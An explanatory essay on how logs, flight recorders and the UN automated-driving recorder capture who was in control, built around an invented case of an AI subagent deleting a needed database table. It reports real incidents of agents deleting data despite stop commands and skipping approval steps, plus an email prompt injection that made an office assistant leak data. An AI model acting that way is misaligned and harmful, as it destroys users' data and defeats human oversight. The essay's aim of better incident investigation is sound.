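# Recording who was in control when people and AI agents act together

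## Why ordinary logs do not show who was in control

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain databases. Often several agents share one job, and people step in only at certain points. When a job goes wrong, someone has to work out which person or program made the key decision. Investigators in aviation, road transport and securities trading have met the same problem with older kinds of automation. In software, investigators usually look first at a log, a file to which a program adds a line each time something happens.

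### The deleted table

In an invented example, Ana works in customer operations and asks an agent to clean up the old customer records. This coordinating agent splits up the job and starts a subagent to handle the database, telling it to remove customer data that nobody uses any more. The subagent finds a table named "customers_old" and decides to delete it.

Normally a command like that would need someone's approval. But three months earlier, Ana's colleague Ben got tired of confirming every database command while setting up test tables, so he added a rule to the team's shared settings that lets agents run database commands without asking. The deletion therefore goes through, even though the finance department still needs the table.

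The database log has one line about the deletion, which records that the user "ana" deleted the table "customers_old" at 15:42. The line is accurate, but it doesn't show that Ana had never heard of the table or that she didn't know about Ben's rule.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use", working in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting. Each action an agent takes through software, such as the deletion, is a tool call. Giving the database work to the subagent was a handoff, because the subagent then decided how to continue. An approval step is the point where an action waits for a person, a rule or another program to allow or refuse it. Ben's rule is a standing approval, which lets later actions through that step without anyone asking again.

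A team could set up a rule like Ben's in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. The team can put a settings file in its shared code repository, and according to Anthropic's documentation, everyone who copies the repository then gets the same permissions. Anthropic notes beside its example files that rules allowing actions take effect only after each person trusts the folder. So in a product like this, Ana would have agreed to trust the folder, probably weeks earlier, but would not have approved the deletion itself. Claude Code also merges the allow rules from several files into one list. Its status screen lists the files it loaded but doesn't show which file supplied which setting.

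### Five questions in place of one

Asking who deleted the table runs together five questions, and in Ana's case they have different answers.

1. Who set the goal? Ana did.
2. Who chose the action? The subagent. Ana wanted old records gone, and deleting this particular table was the subagent's reading of the coordinating agent's paraphrase of her request.
3. Who approved it? Ben, in advance and with no idea that this table existed, through a rule that a program then applied.
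4. Who or what executed it? The subagent sent the command and the database server carried it out, under Ana's login.
5. Who could have stopped it? Ana, if she had been watching and had a stop button that worked in time. Ben, by writing a narrower rule. Possibly the coordinating agent, if it had checked the subagent's plan.

The log line bears only on execution, and even there it gives Ana's login and not the subagent that was using it. (A person and an agent sharing one credential is a problem of its own, with its own remedies.)

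The locus of control is whoever decides what happens next at a given moment. Psychologists use the same phrase for a person's belief about whether their own actions or outside forces shape their life. In Ana's case, the locus of control moved twice, first from Ana to the coordinating agent when she sent her request, and then from that agent to the subagent at the handoff. Each move is a control transition. The database server executed the deletion but never held control in this sense.

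Who could have stopped an action is the easiest question to get wrong, because a control can exist on paper and be useless in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 695 documented incidents and describes several such cases. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, which had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. At a company named PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, using an access token that had been issued for managing internet domains but also allowed it to delete production data. Someone watching the screen would have had the authority to intervene but not enough time to do so.

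Approval steps also fail. In the cases Wang and colleagues list, an agent skips the step, the step is missing for the one operation that matters, an agent inherits the approval rights of the person who was supposed to be involved, or a reviewer has stopped reading and clicks yes. Ben's rule caused the second failure. An investigator who knows only that the company "had human approval" can't distinguish between these failures.

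Wang and colleagues drew their cases from the two main open collections of AI incidents. Neither collection records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether there was a checkpoint. Both rely heavily on press reports, and journalists can't report what a company never logged, so part of the gap probably starts with the companies' own logs.

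### Records for different readers

Engineers keep records for different purposes and choose what to record accordingly, so the database log is not bad just because it does not show who was in control.

A debugging log helps a programmer find faults. It contains whatever that programmer thought might be useful, and few people mind when the system deletes it to free up space. A trace follows one task across several programs. It consists of spans, each covering one timed operation, and helps show which step was slow or where a request failed. An audit trail lets someone other than its maker check later who did what and by what authority. Engineers build crash-protected recorders, such as those in aircraft, to survive events that destroy everything around them, but a recorder that survives may still lack the fact an investigator needs.

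The database in Ana's story could be PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source system. According to notes proposing an audit extension for PostgreSQL, the system's basic statement logging is acceptable for monitoring but falls short of what an audit generally requires. Their example is an auditor who wants to verify that a particular table was created during a documented maintenance window. The extension records more than the basic log. Each entry gives the class of command, the command, the type and name of the object and the full statement, according to documentation from pgEdge, a PostgreSQL vendor. An administrator can add the time, user name, database and process number.

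If Ana's company had been running that extension, the entry would still have been under her name. The entry has no field for who chose or approved the action. Adding one to the database log would not help, because those decisions were made before the statement arrived, inside programs the database has no access to.

### Attribution and blame

Attribution means linking an event to the people and systems whose decisions produced it. It is a finding of fact and does not determine who was at fault.

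Even a perfect record showing that Ben's rule let the deletion through would not settle whether Ben did anything wrong. That also depends on whether the company let staff write such rules, whether a second person looked at the change, and whether anyone could have guessed that agents would one day be working near the finance department's data. A court would want to know who owed a duty to whom. Conversely, a company may reasonably hold Ana answerable for a job she started even though she didn't choose the step that went wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that when a failure lies in what a person could see, stop or undo, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the deployment. Applying that moral claim to a real case still requires attribution, because one has to know who configured what.

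A practical reason for keeping the two apart is that people who expect punishment have a motive to report less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered input from 23 experts on how to report attacks on AI agents, cites European aviation as a counterexample. Its rules combine mandatory reporting with the removal of identifying details and with "just culture", under which reporters are not punished for reporting. The paper also warns that the facts may stay in dispute because the people around an incident can have different accounts of it. Good records reduce that disagreement but may not end it.

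### What an investigator would ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows its approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are in place before the job begins. They are the training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the "scaffolding", which is the code that carries text between model, user and tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as a vague request or a tool with more power than the task needs. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term describes observable behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

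Ana's case combines elements of the last two. "Old" was vague, the subagent had wider database access than the work required, and it took a table's name as proof that nobody used the table.

Ezell and colleagues want to test such explanations using activity logs that cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning. They also want documentation of the system and its changes, and information about the tools. Because full logs contain a lot of private data, an incident report should give only the exact model and system version, the tools involved and what they could do, and logs redacted where necessary. The developer, or the company running the agent, should keep the rest for investigators who ask. That includes the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, and whether the agent got access with the user's credentials, with the developer's,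 through an account the agent created, or with no check at all.

The item about access would have helped Ana a good deal, since it separates the agent from the person whose login it used. A worked example from Ezell and colleagues shows how little an outsider can do without such material. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could establish what happened from the public advisories, but they could only offer two possible explanations for why the assistant complied: either it failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's, or it recognised them and obeyed anyway.

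Their scheme has weak points, some of which they name. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, so it is evidence but not proof of why the model acted. Records may also be deleted before investigators need them. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and Ben's rule was three months old. Under that policy, the subagent's session would still be on file but the session in which Ben wrote the rule would not, so investigators would have to rely on the settings file's version history, if it had one. The list of things to keep also has no separate entry for who or what approved an action. An investigator might find Ben's rule in the scaffolding logs, but only if they knew to look for it.

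Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) come closer to it in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They want monitoring to preserve technical context, including changes to an agent's permissions, and organisational context, such as oversight structures and the routes that approvals and escalations take. Ben's rule fits both kinds of context. They add that preserving enough context is especially hard when several agents work together, and that agents' current memory systems may not support tracing an incident back.

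Pustozerova and colleagues would document, among other things, the full chain of delegation back to whoever started the task, the messages between agents, and whether the agent made each tool call with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity. They also point out that a record of an agent or a person using a web page may show a click at a certain spot, but the investigator needs to know that the spot was an "approve" button. They write about attacks, and nobody attacked Ana's company, but they expect the same description of the agent to be usable for other incidents.

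### Autonomy by design and autonomy in effect

The most useful distinction Pustozerova and colleagues make is between the autonomy a system's design allows and the autonomy the agent had in the events that led to the incident, which they call effective autonomy. Autonomy here is roughly the degree to which an agent acts without a person directing or checking it. At one end of their scale, an agent writes code that exposes private data, and a human presses "approve" and deploys it. At the other end, a user has authorised the agent to run continuously, and it executes insecure code that nobody has looked at. The degree of autonomy can vary with the type of action, the tool and the moment.

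Ana's agents were designed to wait for approval before running database commands, but that afternoon they ran this one without waiting. An investigator relying on the product manual would conclude that somebody had clicked to approve it.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above 40 percent. The default is therefore a rather poor guide to any given session. Automatic approval also does not mean that nobody was paying attention, because experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. These figures cover one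 product, used mostly for programming, over a few months in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic knows much less about agents that other companies build on its models. It estimated that 73 percent of tool calls had a human involved in some way, and treats this as an upper bound because the classifying model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. It also can't reliably join separate requests into one session, so for many of these agents, even Anthropic can't reconstruct how many steps the agent had taken since a person was last involved.

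A single autonomy label is too coarse for an incident, in which one command may wait for a person and the next may not. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, which works for describing a product or a deployment. Wang and colleagues had so little detail in their incident reports that they could code only "low" and "high" autonomy. They concede that "high" covers both a user who approved the plan beforehand and a user who saw only a summary afterwards, though only the first had a chance to prevent anything.

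Pustozerova and colleagues list both kinds of autonomy among the things to document, but write that "future work has to tackle how to document autonomy". This is difficult partly because programs log events, and autonomy isn't an event. Ben's rule kept a question from appearing on Ana's screen, so there was no answer to store. A program can still record the rule it applied and who wrote it, and such entries would have explained much about the missing table.

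## Flight recorders: Air France flight 447

Aircraft recorders can capture lasting conditions as well as events because they measure the same quantities repeatedly, whether or not anything has changed. An investigator can therefore look up whether the autopilot was on at any second of a flight. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board, investigators could look up most of what they wanted to know in this way. The main exception was what the pilot at the controls had seen on his displays.

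### What the two recorders store

Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements and switch positions known as parameters. The data recorder on flight 447's Airbus A330 could store at least 25 hours of data on around 1,300 parameters, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French state's civil aviation accident investigation bureau. The voice recorder kept at least two hours of sound. For the last half hour, each pilot's microphone had its own track, so investigators knew which seat a voice came from.

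US rules list about 90 parameters that a modern airliner must record. One is whether the autopilot is engaged. Another covers the modes of the automatic flight control system, including the autothrottle, which sets engine power (Airbus calls its version autothrust). A mode is what the system is set to do, such as hold an altitude or climb at a fixed rate. The rules require both because a system can be on without doing what the pilots expect.

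Voice recorders overwrite their oldest sound, and the newest rules require them to keep more than two hours. In the United States, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires 25 hours, first on newly built airliners and by 2030 on the existing fleet. European rules already required 25 hours on newly built large aircraft. Flight 447 took off at 22:29, but the surviving sound starts at 00:09. BEA could not determine whether the captain had divided the tasks among his pilots while they prepared the flight. A longer recording would at least have kept what they said in the cockpit before departure.

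### Who had the controls

At about 02:02, the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat was flying and the one in the left seat was monitoring. Eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot disconnected.

The table combines BEA's account with its appendix, *FDR Chronology*, which lists the data recorder's readings almost second by second. Times are in UTC.

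| Time | What happened | Which recorder shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04.6 | The autopilot disconnection alarm sounds | Voice |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects | Data |
| Moments later | The right-seat pilot says "I have the controls" | Voice |
| 02:10:06 | The flight control law changes from normal to alternate | Data |
| 02:10:08 | The autothrust disengages and engine power locks at its current setting | Data |
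| 02:10:16 | The left-seat pilot says "we've lost the speeds" | Voice |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously | Both |
| 02:11:37 | The left-seat pilot says "controls to the left" | Voice |
| 02:11:38 | The left-seat pilot takes control priority | Data |
| 02:11:40 | The right-seat pilot takes priority back, with no announcement | Data for the change, voice for the silence |
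| 02:11:42 | The captain returns | Voice |
| About 02:13:47 | Both pilots move their sticks, and the right-seat pilot says "go ahead you have the controls" | Data and voice |
| 02:14:21 | The right-seat pilot takes priority again | Data |
| 02:14:28 | The recordings end | Both |

The first control transition consisted of three changes within about three seconds. The aircraft lost its autopilot and its autothrust, and its control law changed from normal to alternate. A control law is the set of rules by which computers turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the computers keep the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, a protection that alternate law lacks. A log entry that recorded only "manual control" would have omitted the change of law, and BEA thinks the right-seat pilot may not have been fully aware of it.

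The later transitions were between people. Each pilot on an A330 has a separate sidestick and cannot easily see how the other pilot is using theirs. A button on each stick gives that pilot priority over the other. BEA's report is inconsistent about the first takeover. Its history of the flight says that the left-seat pilot took priority "without any callout", but the same sentence quotes him saying "controls to the left", and the report's analysis treats those words as the callout. The right-seat pilot took priority back about two seconds later, which BEA says "could not be explained".

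The end of the flight shows most clearly why investigators needed both recorders. With only the voice recording, they would conclude that the left-seat pilot had the controls for the last forty seconds, because the right-seat pilot had just handed them over. But the flight data show that both sticks kept moving, and the parameter for simultaneous inputs switched on seven times between 02:13:17 and 02:14:07. The right-seat pilot then took priority and kept it until impact. The data don't show that he had offered to give up control, which is known only from the voice recording.

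BEA lined up the two recordings to within about a tenth of a second by matching alarms that appear in both. Each recording also filled gaps in the other. The first two stall warnings are audible on the voice recording, but each lasted less than a second, too short for the data recorder's stall-warning parameter to register. Sampling can distort the order of events. The data recorder checks the two engines' anti-icing switches only every four seconds, so they appear to come on two seconds apart, although pilots usually operate them together.

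Because each pilot's inputs were recorded, BEA could test what had made the aircraft climb. It fed the stick movements into a simulation of the flight control computers, and the results matched the recorded positions of the tail surfaces until the end of the flight. A second simulation, valid only up to 02:10:54, estimated that if the right-seat pilot had left his stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. Instead, it climbed from about 35,000 feet to almost 38,000 and stalled.

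Even a complete record of the pilots' stick inputs does not show who was in charge. The captain had implicitly left the right-seat pilot as his deputy, but the left-seat pilot was more experienced and had begun to guide decisions before the autopilot disconnected. He then told his colleague several times to descend. BEA concluded that leadership had passed to him without anyone formally transferring command. He was not quite in control, though, because the right-seat pilot agreed to descend but kept climbing. BEA inferred all this from the words on the voice recording, because no recorded parameter shows who has authority.

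### What the right-seat pilot saw

The rules at the time only required flight recorders to record the values displayed on the left side of the cockpit. The two sides normally agree, so one set is enough. On this flight they diverged during the emergency, and the pilot flying was on the right, so the recorder did not capture the values on his display.

BEA could read directly that the left display had shown a wrong speed for 29 seconds, but could establish only that the right display had done so for at most 61 seconds. To find that limit, investigators combined the recorder data with fault messages from flight computers found in the wreckage and maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent by radio. They found that the right-side probe began to freeze between 02:10:03.5 and 02:10:05, thawed temporarily at least once, and was clear for good by 02:10:46. They calculated the shortest and longest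 periods for which it could have been frozen, but could not determine the actual duration.

During that time the left-seat pilot switched the right display to another source of speed data, apparently to give his colleague a valid reading. The original source was about to recover, so the switch made the wrong reading last longer. So an investigator working out what the right-seat pilot saw also needs to know what the left-seat pilot did to the display.

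The flight director matters even more. Its two bars on the main display show which way to steer to follow the path calculated by the automatic system. The pilots never switched it off, but the bars disappeared and returned several times as the speed data failed and recovered. At 02:10:47 they returned in a mode set for a climb of about 1,400 feet per minute and stayed until 02:11:40, through most of the continuous stall warning. The recorder did not store the bars' position, so BEA recalculated it within upper and lower limits and found that they had indicated nose-up when the pilot needed to lower the nose.

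BEA thought it likely that the pilot had tried to follow the bars, but in its recommendations it writes more cautiously that it is "not sure that the crew followed" them. It also gives other possible reasons for his inputs, including surprise, his earlier wish to climb and a fear that the aircraft was going too fast. The data recorder would show the same stick movement in every case. Whether the climb was the pilot's own idea or partly an instruction from the machine depends on what the display showed, and even a better recording would not prove that he was looking at it.

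Some of the values that the recorder did store were easy to misread:

- The speed parameter normally came from the left display. If that speed became invalid, the recorder switched to the right display's speed without marking the change.
- The flight director parameters recorded whether the bars were available, not whether anyone had pressed the buttons. BEA worked out that nobody had, because both sets of bars changed state at the same moments.
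- At 02:10:05 the data show the loss of the second flight director, which normally serves the right side. The bars stayed on the right-hand display anyway, because the other computer took over.

Other displays left no record. BEA had no copy of the weather radar picture, so it had difficulty assessing how the captain had judged the stormy area ahead. The screen for failure messages had only seven lines, and BEA could not tell whether the pilots had cleared any messages to see the rest.

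The stall warning was misleading because it was designed to stop when measured speed fell below 60 knots, where the computers rejected the readings it depended on. At about 02:12:17 the right-seat pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. An investigator who knew only that he had ignored a stall warning would have missed that it stopped as the stall deepened and returned when he lowered the nose.

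### What BEA recommended, and what followed

BEA asked European and US regulators to require that flight recorders capture the position of the flight director bars and the flight parameters shown on the right-hand side. It also asked them to consider requiring data from every source that the aircraft's systems use. Its recommendation to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, was a camera covering the whole instrument panel, with very strict confidentiality rules for the images. A camera would also have shown whether the pilots tried to re-engage the autopilot. The existing recorders could not show this, so a failed attempt to hand control back to the autopilot would have looked the same in the recorded data as no attempt.

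By then, investigators had been asking for cameras for ten years "without any real progress having been made", in BEA's words. BEA's final report lists changes already under way to speed probes, pilot training and the rules for relieving the captain, but none to recorders.

ICAO has since adopted a standard for recording what electronic displays show and which switches the crew operate. It applies only to large aircraft types whose makers applied for certification from 2023 onwards, so it excludes nearly every airliner now flying. BEA had more success with a simpler recommendation, that the beacons that help searchers find a recorder under water should transmit for 90 days. That is now the international standard, up from 30 days in 2009.

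### The mode and what the crew believed

The pilots of flight 447 knew that the autopilot had disconnected. On Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed while landing at San Francisco in July 2013, the crew's belief about the automation's mode differed from the recorded mode. The pilot flying wanted to descend but selected an autopilot mode that started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that does not control speed. Neither pilot at the controls nor the observer noted the change, according to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, included the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" in the probable cause. Its contributing factors included the complexity of the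 automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it. NTSB staff slides show that turning both flight directors off at the same time would have restored speed control, but the pilots always left one on. The monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet. According to GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014), the airline argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain the proper speed even in HOLD.

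The two accidents show the need to record separately which mode was engaged, what inputs each party made and what the person was shown. No instrument could measure what the Asiana crew believed, so investigators have to infer beliefs from mismatches among these three records, helped by anything people said aloud. On flight 447, the right-seat pilot said "I have the impression we have speed" and then pulled the thrust levers to idle, which is good evidence that he feared going too fast.

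For Ana's deleted table, the mode is whether database commands had to wait for approval at 15:42. The inputs are Ana's request, the coordinating agent's instruction, the subagent's command and Ben's rule, each recorded under the name of whoever supplied it. They should include attempts that had no effect, such as a stop command that an agent never obeyed. Ana was shown a screen with no question on it, and a log can record that only if someone designs it to.

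### How far the comparison goes

Flight recorder evidence is strong partly because engineers fix the parameters in advance and document how to decode them, so a stick position means the same thing on every flight. The storage is also built to survive. These recorders lay under 3,900 metres of water for 23 months. Technicians dried the memory boards in an oven and replaced damaged parts on the voice recorder. When the manufacturer's equipment produced sound tracks a few dozen seconds short, BEA read the memory chips directly and rebuilt the files. The aircraft also had an unprotected recorder for the airline's own use, but its disk was too badly damaged to add any evidence.

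The investigators were also independent of the airline and the manufacturer, although they needed the manufacturers' help to decode some of the data. The BEA investigates only to improve safety and leaves the courts to assign blame. With software agents, the company whose product failed usually owns the logs, decides how long to keep them and reads them first.

Agents are also harder to record in other ways. A cockpit has two sets of controls and a known crew, while an agent may receive a new tool or start a new subagent mid-job. Much of its input is ordinary language, such as Ana's word "old", which has no fixed meaning. BEA could rerun the flight control computers and get the same movements, but a language model given the same request twice may act differently. A rerun of the model can therefore show that an explanation is possible, but not that it is what happened.

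The timescale also differs. Most of the decisions BEA wanted to reconstruct from flight 447 were made within a few hours, so a recorder that keeps only the last 25 hours would have covered them. Ben, however, wrote his rule three months before the deletion. An agent's log can overwrite old records of fast-changing activity in the same way, but it has to keep standing approvals for as long as they remain in force and for some time afterwards.

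## Automated cars: the UN rule on recording handovers

Cars that can drive themselves on motorways carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which is simpler than a flight data recorder. It makes an entry only when something changes, such as when the driver switches the automation on or turns the steering wheel to take over. To find out who was driving at 08:20, an investigator looks for the last such entry before then. If it shows the automation coming on at 08:12, the automation was driving.

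This suits software, which logs events such as automation starting or stopping. But it also makes each entry matter more. If a DSSAD misses a takeover, the record shows the car driving itself until the next entry, whereas a flight recorder's next sample corrects a missed one.

UN Regulation 157 requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) in every vehicle with an automated lane keeping system. The regulation comes from WP.29, the forum for vehicle rules at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. An automated lane keeping system steers, accelerates and brakes on roads that have a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version of the regulation capped the system's speed at 60 km/h, and the cap is now 130 km/h. While the system is on, it drives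 the car, and the driver can use the car's screen for other things. With driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver has to keep watching the road, and a crash can lead to a court dispute over what the car's data show.

### What goes into an entry

Section 8 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lists the events that the recorder must store and, for two of them, the possible reasons.

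| Event | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| The system comes on | None listed |
| The system goes off | The driver used the off switch, steered, accelerated while holding the wheel, or braked while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand (a request that the driver take over) | Planned event, unplanned event, driver unavailable, driver absent or unbuckled, system failure, driver braked, driver accelerated, driver used the indicator |
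| The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input | None listed |
| An emergency manoeuvre starts or ends | None listed |
| A minimum risk manoeuvre starts | None listed |
| The system detects a collision, or the crash recorder's trigger fires | None listed |
| The system or the vehicle fails severely | None listed |
| The car starts, ends or breaks off a lane change, or deliberately crosses a lane marking | None listed |

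A planned event might be reaching the motorway exit the driver means to take. Unplanned events include roadworks and bad weather. The system makes an emergency manoeuvre when moderate braking would no longer prevent a collision. It makes a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can involve stopping the car, if the driver ignores a transition demand or there is a serious fault.

Each entry gives the event, the reason for it if there is one, the date and the time. The time is in whole seconds and must be accurate to within one second. An investigator must also be able to tell which version of the driving software the car had at that moment, since an update can change how the car behaves.

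The system switches off only in response to something the driver does, and it matters whether the driver is holding the wheel. Braking firmly with both hands on the wheel counts as taking over, so the system switches off. If the driver brakes with no hands on the wheel, the system stays on and issues a transition demand, with the driver's braking as the reason. For a few seconds the driver controls the speed while the car steers, which a log field with only the values "human" and "system" couldn't record.

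That case also shows why the reason belongs in the entry. Someone who read only "transition demand" would probably think the automation had met something it couldn't handle, when the driver's own foot set off the request. The 2023 text lists eight reasons for a transition demand, while the original listed seven, without the indicator. With a fixed list, an investigator can also see when a reason is missing. The database log in Ana's case recorded an event but no reason. An entry modelled on the DSSAD's would have recorded that the command passed the approval step because of a standing approval written by Ben.

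The entry for suppressed input covers a rarer situation. If a driver's movement of the controls is about to cause a collision, the system may weaken or block it. A recorder that stored only what the car did would make the driver look passive. The DSSAD's entry shows that the driver tried to act, although it needn't state which control the driver moved or how far.

Other attempts by the driver are not on the list of events to record. If the driver tries to switch the system on when it is unavailable, the car must show this on a display, but the recorder doesn't have to log the attempt. Nor does it have to log a turn of the wheel too weak or too short to count as an override. The threshold for steering depends partly on whether the driver is paying attention, which the system has to judge from the direction of the driver's eyes or head. The car therefore has a second-by-second estimate of whether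 the driver is looking at the road, but the regulation doesn't require the recorder to keep it. Crash investigators would surely want it, for much the same reason that BEA wanted the speeds on the right-hand display.

WP.29 chose not to require a record of every lane change. The recorder has to keep the start of a lane change only if a collision, an emergency manoeuvre, a broken-off lane change or a crash recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds, or if the driver overrides the system within five seconds. A recorder following this rule has to hold each lane-change entry for 30 seconds before it can discard it.

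The names of events need care. A lane change "procedure" begins when the indicator comes on, whereas the "manoeuvre" begins when a front tyre crosses the line. The 2023 list includes abandoned procedures. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a proposal to change that entry to abandoned manoeuvres. Under the old wording, a car that abandoned the lane change after only signalling could leave the same entry as one that swerved back from the next lane. WP.29 has continued to revise the regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs (2025) lists another amendment as adopted in June 2025.

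The scheme depends on only the system or the driver being able to control the car. If the system switches off, the driver must be in control, so the entry doesn't need to name a recipient. It doesn't identify the driver either, so the data look the same if a couple swap seats at a service station. In Ana's case, an entry saying that the coordinating agent had given up control of the database work wouldn't show who received it. A record for agents therefore has to name both who gave up control and who received it in each transition.

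### A request and a takeover

In an invented crash, Lena is on her way to work with the automation on when the car reaches roadworks where the lane markings are missing. The recorder holds these entries:

| Time | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 08:12:40 | The system comes on | |
| 08:31:07 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 08:31:12 | The system goes off | Driver steered |
| 08:31:13 | The system detects a collision | |
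| 08:31:13 | The crash recorder's trigger fires | |

The automation was driving until 08:31:12. The request at 08:31:07 didn't change that, because an active system must keep driving while it waits for the driver. If Lena had done nothing, the car would have had to begin a minimum risk manoeuvre.

If the recorder made a single entry for the handover, timed at the request, Lena would seem to have been driving for six seconds before the crash, with ample time to brake. If the entry were timed at her takeover, she would seem to have grabbed the wheel from a working system, unprompted, and hit something a second later. Both versions are unfair to her, and the recorder can avoid them only by storing the request and the takeover separately. The list of reasons also shows that these are separate events, since the system has to issue a transition demand when the driver isn't in the seat to take control.

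Agent software has the same gap between asking and answering. When an agent asks Ana whether to go ahead, she may be at lunch, and the decision isn't hers until she reads the question. A log that records only her eventual "yes" doesn't show how long the question went unanswered. Switching a coding agent to a freer permission mode is also a transition, and a log would miss it if it recorded only the actions that follow.

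Lena's entries also omit the stronger warning she should have felt before taking over. The first warning must include a visual signal and either a sound or something she can feel, such as a vibration. Within four seconds, it must grow stronger and, in a moving car, include something she can feel. The seat or the wheel should therefore have been shaking by 08:31:11, about a second before she took over. An investigator has to infer this warning from the design the authorities approved and assume the car followed it.

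### What whole seconds leave open

The time stamps for Lena's takeover and the crash are one second apart. If the recorder drops fractions of a second, she might have turned the wheel at 12.0 seconds past the minute and crashed at 13.9, or turned it at 12.9 and crashed at 13.0. At 100 km/h, the car would have travelled about 53 metres under her control in the first case and about 3 metres in the second. She might have had a chance to do something useful in the first case, but not in the second.

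That calculation assumes that one clock stamped both entries, so any error in it cancels out. The regulation allows each stamp to be wrong by up to a second in either direction. If the errors were independent, the true gap could be as long as three seconds, and the stamps alone wouldn't prove that she steered before the crash.

When several entries have the same timestamp, the record has to show their order. If Lena's steering and the collision were both stamped 08:31:13, the order would show whether she turned the wheel before the crash or the impact threw her against it. But it wouldn't show whether she had been driving for 50 milliseconds or 900.

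The entries also don't give the direction in which she steered. The DSSAD entry would be the same whether she swerved into a barrier that the car would have missed, or saw a van that the car had not detected and nearly got round it. Cars often have a separate crash recorder, called an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed around an impact. Regulation 157 therefore requires that an investigator can read the two records together and get at least the last 30 seconds of DSSAD events before the crash recorder's trigger. If there were no DSSAD events in those 30 seconds, the car must supply the last time the system came on or went off since the driver started the car, because the last change is the only way to tell from the DSSAD who was driving.

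National law may require the exported file to omit the date, the clock time and anything else that identifies the vehicle or its owner. The file then gives each event's time relative to the trigger. Lena's file would show a transition demand six seconds before the trigger and a takeover one second before it, which is enough to reconstruct the handover without revealing where or on what date she was driving.

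### How long the record lasts

When the recorder's memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote in Regulation 157 cites a study by one participating country that equates 2,500 time stamps with six months' use, but this figure is under consideration and is not a binding minimum. The manufacturer must document the capacity, and national law sets how long the data must stay available.

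Over six months, that rate works out at about 14 entries a day. A trip in which the driver switches the system on, gets a transition demand and takes over uses three entries, so the estimate allows for four or five such trips a day. Because the memory holds a limited number of entries, it covers a shorter period for people who use the automation more, and a sales representative who spends the day on motorways could fill it well before six months are up.

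The data must survive impacts as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests, and investigators must be able to read them even if the car has lost its main power supply. For buses and heavier trucks, manufacturers can instead show that the storage device passes a shock test and mount it somewhere protected. The data must be available through the car's ordinary diagnostic socket, and the manufacturer must explain how to read them. This should spare road investigators the kind of work BEA's technicians did on flight 447's memory chips. The recorder must also be able to signal to the driving system that it is working, which matters because it can go an hour without recording anything if nothing changes.

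Regulation 157 requires only "adequate protection" against manipulation such as erasing data. The manufacturer chooses the method and must demonstrate it to the approval inspectors. A locked memory might satisfy this rule even if nobody could detect that someone had got past the lock.

### Control and liability

The recorder's purpose narrowed as governments worked out the rules. Doherty (2021), in *Regulatory advances in highly automated driving*, quotes the UN's earlier framework document, which called for data to "establish the cause of any crash" and to identify the status of both the automation and the driver. By September 2022, the expert group on recorders had told GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, that the main objective was to monitor overall safety performance and identify when the automation was in control, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.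 GRVA agreed that people could use the data for other purposes, including liability, but that liability was not the primary goal.

This partly explains the one-second stamps, though the report doesn't draw that link. A regulator who wants to know how often drivers take over after a request can work with whole seconds, because small errors matter little across thousands of handovers. But a court deciding Lena's case has only one handover to examine, and fractions of a second may matter a great deal.

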